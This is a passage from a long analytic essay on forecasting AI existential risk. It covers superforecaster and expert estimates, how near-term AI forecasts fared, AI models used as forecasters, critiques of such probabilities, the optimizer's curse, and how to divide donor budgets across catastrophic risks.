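Much of the disagreement between the two groups concerned speed. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes are much broader than existential catastrophe, but the sceptics' estimate shows that they did not think AI was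 safe. They mostly thought the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a cleverer species has often led to the extinction of less clever ones.

Field (2025) offers a different explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*. In his survey of 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and he suggests teaching the concepts first. But people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their lack of familiarity could result from their scepticism. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. The sceptics in the 2023 project had spent weeks on the arguments and still put the risk at about one in a thousand, which makes it doubtful that teaching the concepts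 would end the disagreement.

### How the nearer forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
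| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance and sees it happen has not necessarily made a mistake, but these results can still be evidence for one group's forecasts over the other's. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so they are far from independent, and the evidence is probably closer to what a single question would provide.

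The experts lost this advantage on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The medians of many forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

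The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk in 2100 were all close to zero, so the short-run scores did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, although people had hoped they would. But noise may have hidden a real correlation, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events or slow trends, so people could score well by expecting little to happen. Forecasting skill may still carry over to existential risk, but nobody can yet use a forecaster's score to choose between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

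It might seem that the superforecasters' poor record on AI progress discredits their low estimates of AI risk. It does so only to the extent that those estimates depended on slow progress. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now accepts that she was wrong about the speed should raise her estimate about fourfold, and would still be well below the experts. (The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so the increase is approximate.)

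The AI forecasts have been no more accurate since. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself in October. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly off.

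The worst misses were in mathematics. Todd notes that in December 2024 the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at 5%. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years.

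These errors concern what AI can do, but a forecast of catastrophe also depends on what happens once AI has those capabilities. Todd finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This forecasting record is a good reason to distrust an estimate that relies on AI developing slowly, but it doesn't test beliefs about whether capable systems will turn on people or whether people would manage to stop them.

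### Current figures

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about global catastrophes, using the same definition as the tournament. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

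In September the institute added the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of weekly forecasts by AI models. It uses four of the most capable models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard's figures below are the medians for 10 September 2026, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also gives the panel's figures without a scenario.

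| Global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

None of these is an estimate of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction by AI, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. Quoting the panel's 10% as the chance that everyone dies overstates the panel's estimate and omits its condition.

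Estimates are much higher when the definition includes less severe outcomes. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as "catastrophic". The experts put the chance of such an outcome above 10% if the world carries on as it is.

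The panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. Four years earlier, before most of the progress that surprised forecasters, the tournament's AI experts had put it at 12%. The drop is more likely to come from using different experts, recruited in a different way, than from a fall in the danger. Adding more experts would help only up to a point, because averaging doesn't remove uncertainty that they all share. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

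The panel's scenarios are useful because they show what the estimates depend on. The estimated risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. A reader who thinks progress is closer to rapid can use the higher figures without relying on the panel to predict progress, which is the skill forecasters have most clearly lacked.

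### Forecasts by AI models

The AI models give higher probabilities than the panel, and their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The argument for considering these estimates is the models' record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own ongoing test.

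Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. However, a separate test supports the institute. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of ten professional forecasters and ten bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance, whereas they had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

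Matching superforecasters on those questions is weak evidence that a model can accurately forecast catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and their long-range accuracy is unknown. Data on existential risk are also extremely sparse, and in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters observe that AI does worse where data are sparse than where they are plentiful.

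On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters also start from the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters, human and AI, on the August leaderboard improved on that price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, it found none that reliably did. A model asked about catastrophe in 2100 has no such price to start from, but it can find other people's published estimates with a web search, and its answer may repeat them. The dashboard's 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% given by the tournament's AI experts. That may be a coincidence, but it would be rash to count the two sets of estimates as independent evidence.

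Alexander lists further gaps. About a year ago, the institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) than on ordinary ones. Anyone deciding whether to pay for prevention has to know how much paying would reduce the risk, which is a conditional question. The institute is now testing whether models can predict cause and effect in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. Human and AI forecasters have also both kept failing to predict AI progress, on which so much of the risk depends.

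### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore these figures. In their view, a policymaker who imposes burdens on people owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and an expert's estimate of 10% isn't enough. They consider the ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that each fails for AI.

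Forecasters can base estimates on a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. Insurers, for example, predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Even a large reference class may include nothing close to extinction in scale. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years, but the recorded death tolls span about three orders of magnitude and the extension adds seven more.

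A forecaster can instead reason from a theory. This works for asteroids because physics connects the size of an impact to its frequency and effects, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. People can still break the problem into steps and multiply, as Ord did, but the errors in the steps multiply too. titotal recalls that in 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won the nomination, and the stages were probably not independent, because a candidate strong enough to pass the early ones was likely to pass the rest.

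That leaves judgement as the basis for the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. People trust the judgement of forecasters with good track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that.

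F is better, but only on the 1% of events that are rarer than G's minimum, and only slightly better on those. Call the minimum $\epsilon$. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average advantage is of order $\epsilon^2$. After $N$ events, luck still moves the average by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For the advantage to stand out from the luck, the number of events must be around

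$$N \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = 10^8.$$

That is a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, a common alternative based on squared errors, it is about a trillion.

The numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If both predicted the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 would be enough. An organiser could also ask only about events with a true probability below 1%. F's average advantage per event is then about $\epsilon/4$, with a variance of about $\epsilon/4$ as well, so for F to have a 95% chance of winning takes roughly

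$$N \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{4}{\epsilon} \approx 1{,}100.$$

A tournament could detect this habit if it included about a thousand questions on rare events that resolve soon. In the 2022 tournament, 38 questions of all kinds have resolved so far. Someone who is good at predicting rare floods and coups might still be bad at predicting AI, so the missing reference class is the more serious part of the objection.

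Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. One is that worried people are more likely to enter the field. Another is the way forecasts are scored. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong receives an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% about a one-in-a-million event loses almost nothing. A forecaster who is unsure will therefore lean towards the upper end of her range. More exactly, they add in a note, the rule rewards her for reporting the mean of the range, although the median might be closer to what we would call her belief. A donor needs the mean, however, so the donor in the earlier example, who was torn between 0.1% and 1%, was right to use the average, 0.55%.

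Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no reference class for that claim either. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to low estimates as well as high ones, and asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that would help if the risk is high.

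A government also can't avoid estimating the risk by declining to name a number. If it rejects a precaution that would be worth taking at a risk of 1%, it is acting as though the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor have at least a rough figure in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%.

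They answer the first reply by arguing that the burden of proof is unequal, because people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify doing so. That seems right for a ban on releasing AI models. It is a much weaker objection to paying for safety research, which restricts nobody, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. So their argument still allows the donor in the worked example to use an estimate, with appropriate caution.

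They would like forecasters to predict milestones instead, such as AI's scores on particular tests or its effects on the economy, since those forecasts resolve and can build a track record. Forecasters have now made many such predictions, and they have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Another reader argued that even better forecasting would not show what the risk from AI would be without a given policy. Deciding on a policy requires comparing the risk with and without it. The risk from asteroids without human action is clear, but AI has no such baseline, because companies work on keeping their systems under control simply to have something they can sell.

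### When the estimate is very low

Distrust of the numbers is often taken as a reason to treat the risk as small. For one kind of estimate it is a reason to do the opposite. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the scientists have calculated the chance of catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. Write $s$ for the chance that the argument is sound, $p_{\text{sound}}$ for the chance of catastrophe if it is, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ for the chance of catastrophe if it isn't. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

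$$s\,p_{\text{sound}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{flawed}}.$$

The report gives only $p_{\text{sound}}$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks excellent, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. A possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the scientists made a mistake.

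One in 1,000 is a fair or even lenient guess at the chance that a paper is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential safety paper put the chance below two in a billion for each year that an American collider ran. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

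The case for the collider's safety contained a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. But nobody would be here to notice if the Earth hadn't survived, so its survival doesn't by itself show that such collisions are safe. Two researchers pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw did no harm.

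Additional uncertainty is likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because nearly every alternative is higher, though in principle it could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. When the estimate is 10%, a small chance of error might change it to 10.001%, which is too small a difference to matter. Independent arguments for the same conclusion also make it more reliable, because all of them would have to fail together.

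The tournament's superforecasters put extinction by AI before 2030 at one in a million. If there were a 1% chance that their reasoning was badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 0.1%, that possibility alone would contribute a risk of one in 100,000, ten times their estimate. They may have allowed for this already, since a forecaster's probability is supposed to account for her own possible mistakes, but one in a million leaves very little room for them.

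The same arithmetic applies to the two sides of the 2023 project. Take a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% but gives the concerned group a 1% chance of being right about their 20%. Her overall estimate should be

$$0.99 \times 0.12\% + 0.01 \times 20\% \approx 0.32\%.$$

If we treat existential catastrophe as extinction for this example, that raises her estimate above the break-even probability of 0.24%, so she switches from the charity to prevention. A concerned participant who gives the sceptics a 50% chance of being right lowers their estimate only to about 10%, and still chooses prevention.

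This method gives a lot of influence to anyone who names a large number, so the 1% needs a reason behind it. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked whether Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed says 5%, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Ed has treated his ignorance as evidence of danger. The sceptic has more to go on than Ed, because she has heard the other side's arguments, but after eight weeks the two groups still disagreed about how much weight those arguments deserve.

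## Comparing causes when the estimates are uncertain

A donor who has decided to spend money on preventing catastrophes still has to divide it among AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other risks, and that division depends on how the risks compare. If only the AI estimate is ten times too high, too much of the money goes to AI. If every estimate is ten times too high, the ratios between them are still correct, and so are the shares of the budget, though the donor may have been wrong to prefer prevention to a malaria charity, because that choice depends on the actual probability.

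An error common to all the estimates leaves each risk's share of the total unchanged only if it multiplies every estimate by the same factor. For example, adding one percentage point to every estimate keeps the risks in the same order, but turns 10% and 0.1%, a ratio of 100, into 11% and 1.1%, a ratio of 10.

### What a tenfold error does to a budget

Suppose a donor has a budget $B$ to divide between AI and engineered pandemics, and that nobody else is spending anything on either. Returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the spending on a cause does the same amount of good. Write $w_A$ and $w_P$ for the importance of the two causes, which combines how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much of the risk money can remove. If the donor spends $x$ on AI, the good done is

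$$w_A \ln x + w_P \ln (B-x).$$

This is largest when the last dollar does equal good in both places, so that $w_A/x = w_P/(B-x)$. AI's share of the budget is then

$$\frac{x}{B} = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_P}.$$

If the two causes are equally important, each should get 50% of the budget. A donor who overstates the AI risk tenfold gives AI 10/11 of the money, or about 91%. The last column below shows what share of the budget the error wastes, meaning how much less money a donor with correct estimates would need to do the same amount of good.

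| AI risk overstated by a factor of | AI's share of the budget | Budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 6% |
| 3 | 75% | 13% |
| 10 | 91% | 43% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

The threefold error that Ord allowed for in his own estimates is tolerable in this example, but a tenfold error is not.

With constant returns, where every dollar spent on a cause does as much good as the one before, the donor should give everything to whichever cause looks better. If AI and pandemics are equally important, even a 1% overestimate of AI's importance would then raise its share from half to all of the budget, but this does no harm because a dollar does the same good in either cause. But if pandemics are five times as important and a tenfold error puts AI ahead, the donor loses four-fifths of the good the money could have done.

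Most donors also have to consider what others are already spending. A tenfold difference in probability can easily matter less than how neglected and how tractable the causes are. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from pandemics is 1%, while AI receives $1 billion a year and pandemics receive $50 million. If returns are logarithmic and each doubling of spending removes the same share of either risk, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the risk divided by current spending. The next dollar then does twice as much good on pandemics, which remain the better choice until their funding reaches $100 million. If each doubling removed four times as large a share of pandemic risk as of AI risk, pandemics would remain the better choice up to $400 million.

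### The optimizer's curse

When a researcher chooses the cause with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose three threats each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the researcher estimates each one independently. Each estimate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, so the estimates are correct on average. But at least one of the three will be 3% seven times in eight, so the highest estimate averages 2.75% rather than 2%.

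A fourth threat might also have a true probability of 2% but be harder to study, so that its estimate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%. It would rank first half of the time, and whenever it did, its estimate would be double the true probability. Threats with noisier estimates rank first more often, and by a larger margin than they should.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. In its example, three options are all worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate then appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The overestimate shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option looks best. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their figures.

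The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy, that option is still the best bet, though it is worth less than it seems. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the ranking itself may be wrong. Noise usually does vary this much among estimates of existential risks, where people compare asteroids, which astronomers can count, with AI systems that nobody has built yet.

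### A simulation with existential risks

In June 2026 the blogger titotal simulated how large the curse might be for existential risks. The simulation has three steps:

1. Draw 100 threats, each with a true probability of at least one in 10 million. Higher probabilities are rarer: each time the bar rises tenfold, a tenth as many threats clear it. Statisticians call this pattern a power law.
2. Multiply each true probability by a random error to get the researcher's estimate. About 68% of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth. titotal chose this figure after looking at how widely experts' answers vary.
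3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare the estimate with the truth.

Over several thousand runs, the top threat typically had an estimated probability of around 1% and a true probability of around one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of more than 50,000 with 100 threats and about 1,000 with 10. Reducing the typical error by one order of magnitude reduced the overestimate about a hundredfold.

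In another version, titotal made half of the threats "speculative", with errors of about two orders of magnitude, and half "grounded", with errors of about one. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as likely as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually four times as likely as the speculative one. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, but titotal argues that someone who starts with those figures and thinks the AI estimate is much less certain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger.

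GiveWell makes this kind of correction for its charities. It cut its estimate for deworming programmes by a factor of about eight because so much of the evidence came from a single trial. titotal looked for similar adjustments to existential risk estimates and found none.

The weakest assumption is the power law, as titotal accepts. Earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but that evidence covers small and large events of the same kind, while the simulation compares different kinds of danger. The results also depend heavily on this assumption. Only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a list of 100 threats contains one. If a researcher in the simulation reports a 1% risk, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, even before anyone considers the reasons for it.

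Another objection is that independent errors should put a different threat first on each run, but AI, pandemics and nuclear war are consistently near the top of real rankings. titotal replies that the people making the rankings know and influence one another, so they may be making the same mistake. They may be, but if errors are shared across many threats as well as across people, the curse should be weaker than in the simulation. titotal doesn't treat the factor of 50,000 as a measurement, and thinks these dangers deserve attention even if they are very unlikely to kill everyone.

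### Risks that nobody can analyse

People may also stay worried about obscure risks without making an error. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) considers someone who first hears a plausible argument that some danger might end humanity. That person could reasonably give a 10% chance to its being a major risk, which leaves about a 90% chance that a clear answer would be reassuring.

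Some dangers can be studied well enough to find out whether they are major risks. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that overpopulation would bring disaster, but it turned out not to be a major risk. Climate scientists can draw on tested models, records of past temperature changes and well-defined quantities such as sea level. People who study misaligned AI have had to rely on analogies and arguments about vague concepts such as "intelligence" and "objectives". So worry about climate change falls as the evidence comes in, while worry about AI changes little.

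A reader commented under *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that 10% was too high a starting point. If 99 in 100 such worries fade to a 1% risk and the other one proves certain to kill everyone, the starting figure should be

$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 2\%.$$

Garfinkel answered that he meant only the most plausible dangers, and that a first guess below 1% would be right for something like the collapse of honeybee populations.

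The philosopher David Thorstad sees a similar pattern and is more critical of it. His blog series "Exaggerating the Risks" argues that many estimates of existential risk are far too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and rest on very little evidence. He calls the way concern shifts towards dangers that are hard to assess "regression to the inscrutable".

Thorstad's first case is climate change. Ord put the existential risk from it at one in 1,000 over the next century. Thorstad contrasts that figure with John Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism*, a report of hundreds of pages that had 19 expert reviewers. Halstead puts the most likely warming at around 2.7°C and the chance of 4°C at about 5%. He concludes that the chance of climate change killing everyone is close to zero.

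Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, while Halstead's conclusion covers only extinction. A reader of Ord's 2024 talk pointed out that between 2014 and 2022 the UN's climate panel came to expect serious harm at lower temperatures, which could offset some of the good news about warming.

Even if Thorstad is right about climate change, correcting the estimate would move little money. A donor who followed Ord's numbers and assumed logarithmic returns and equal tractability would already give climate change only about a hundredth of what they gave AI. The climate case matters more as a warning about the other estimates, because climate risk turned out to be smaller than the early guess when researchers studied it closely, and nobody has been able to study AI risk in the same way.

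### What a cautious correction can miss

A donor who takes the optimizer's curse seriously should move each estimate towards what seemed likely before anyone studied that particular threat, and should move the noisiest estimates furthest. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the estimate, $m$ the logarithm of the risk from a typical threat, $\sigma$ the spread of true risks around $m$, and $\tau$ the spread of errors in the estimate. If both spreads follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the corrected value is

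$$m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(x-m).$$

Suppose a typical threat has a probability of one in 10,000, and true probabilities vary around this by about a factor of ten. Somebody estimates a speculative threat at 10%, with errors of about a factor of 100, and a well-studied threat at one in 1,000, with errors of about a factor of three. The correction cuts the speculative threat to about one in 2,500 and the well-studied one to about one in 1,600, so the well-studied threat is now the more likely of the two.

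But these corrected values are medians, and the donor needs averages. The average risk is about one in 300 for the speculative threat and one in 930 for the well-studied one, so the speculative threat ranks higher again. Its risk is probably the lower of the two, but it has a 6% chance of being above 1%, compared with 0.4% for the other. The correction has cut the ratio between the two estimated risks from 100 to about three. With equal tractability and logarithmic returns, the speculative threat's share of the budget would fall from 99% to 76%.

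The difference between medians and averages also affects titotal's result. In that model, a threat estimated at 1% has a median true probability of about one in three million, but an average of about one in 85,000. The estimate is therefore about 850 times too high for a donor's purposes, which is still an enormous error but much smaller than the factor of about 30,000 implied by the median.

Garfinkel gives an analogy that shows why someone might sensibly put money into a risk that will probably prove to be a false alarm. Imagine two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays and a 90% chance of being the kind that never does. You can't see the winnings as you play. One machine has a model number, so you phone the manufacturer and learn that it almost certainly never pays. The other has no markings. You should keep playing the unmarked machine, even though it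 probably never pays either. (The analogy needs the number of machines to be small. With many marked machines, you would soon find one that certainly pays.)

If a 10% credence in a danger already accounts for how weak the evidence is, lowering it because the danger is speculative would count the same uncertainty twice. Conclusive evidence would probably lower the credence to almost zero but might raise it to nearly 100%, and these possibilities, weighted by their probability, average 10%. A real but new danger would look speculative at first, so a donor who always discounted speculative dangers heavily would neglect it until better evidence arrived, which might be too late.

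The adjusted estimate therefore depends heavily on which typical threat it is moved towards. titotal's simulation starts with nearly all threats below one in a million. Another reader of Garfinkel's post thought that if people are going to build AI systems more powerful than humans, starting from a 50% chance of existential catastrophe "might not be unreasonable". There is so little direct evidence that people with such different starting points will probably still disagree widely after considering it.

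### AI's share of catastrophic risk

Forecasters have also estimated AI's share of the total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey of May and June 2026, each panelist estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI and the chance of one from any cause. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the risk that each expert attributes to AI. For this century, the median share was 67% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

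In the rapid scenario, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone, which leaves roughly 5% for everything else. In the slow scenario, the AI figure was 2%. If that is 30% of the total risk, the total is about 7%, which again leaves roughly 5%. These remainders are approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. AI's share seems to change mainly because the estimated AI risk changes, while the estimated risk from other causes stays about the same.

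If a donor's spending followed these shares, AI would get less than a third of the budget in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. But the survey didn't cover what money could achieve, and these are shares of the risk of global catastrophe, not of extinction. It is also hard to say which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, better disease monitoring might save more lives than AI safety research, however the deaths were classified.

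### Several catastrophes at once

When policies are very expensive, the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on what society does about the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) give an example in *Averting Catastrophes* with two catastrophes, each of which would halve future consumption. Averting either would cost 35% of all present and future consumption. If the other threat remains, averting one is worth giving up 40%. Each policy therefore passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should adopt only one.

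Giving up consumption hurts more when you have less of it. Averting both catastrophes is worth 60% of consumption, not 80%. If society has already given up 40% to avert one of them, averting the other is worth at most 20 of the remaining 60 points. That is 33% of what is left, less than the 35% it would cost.

Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let $w_i$ be the share of consumption that averting catastrophe $i$ is worth, $\tau_i$ the share it costs, and $\eta$ a measure of how much people dislike risk, assumed to be greater than one. They convert both shares into changes in well-being,

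$$B_i = (1-w_i)^{1-\eta}-1, \qquad K_i = (1-\tau_i)^{1-\eta}-1,$$

and society should choose the set of catastrophes $S$ that maximises

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i \in S} B_i}{\prod_{i \in S}(1+K_i)}.$$

Under this rule, an error about one catastrophe can lead to the wrong decision about another. Suppose that $\eta$ is 3, that averting a war costs 20% of consumption, and that averting a plague costs 10% and is worth 20%. If averting the war is worth 30%, society should avert both catastrophes, but if averting the war is worth 60%, society should avert only the war. A government that estimates 60% when the true value is 30% will therefore leave people exposed to the plague, even if its estimates for the plague are correct.

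Dealing with catastrophes in order, worst first, can fail too. In another of their examples, averting the largest of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting each of the other two costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society could avert only one, it should choose the largest, but the best policy is to avert only the two smaller ones.

They also applied the rule to seven dangers, using figures they call speculative. With $\eta$ at 2, society should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With $\eta$ at 4, it should also avert the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms.

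The ordinary one-at-a-time test works when the projects are few and small compared with the economy. It also works if well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. A donor dividing a few million dollars can therefore ignore the problem. It matters for budgets like the 15.8% of GDP that Jones's model recommends for AI alone, because a government that calculated such a budget separately for each danger and added them up could spend far too much. (The seven catastrophes reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly, so the exact results don't carry over to extinction.)

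### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Thorstad and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* have all argued that concern about existential risk takes attention and money from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, an inflated estimate does damage well beyond the budgets of people who worry about extinction.

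Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

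The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be chance. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

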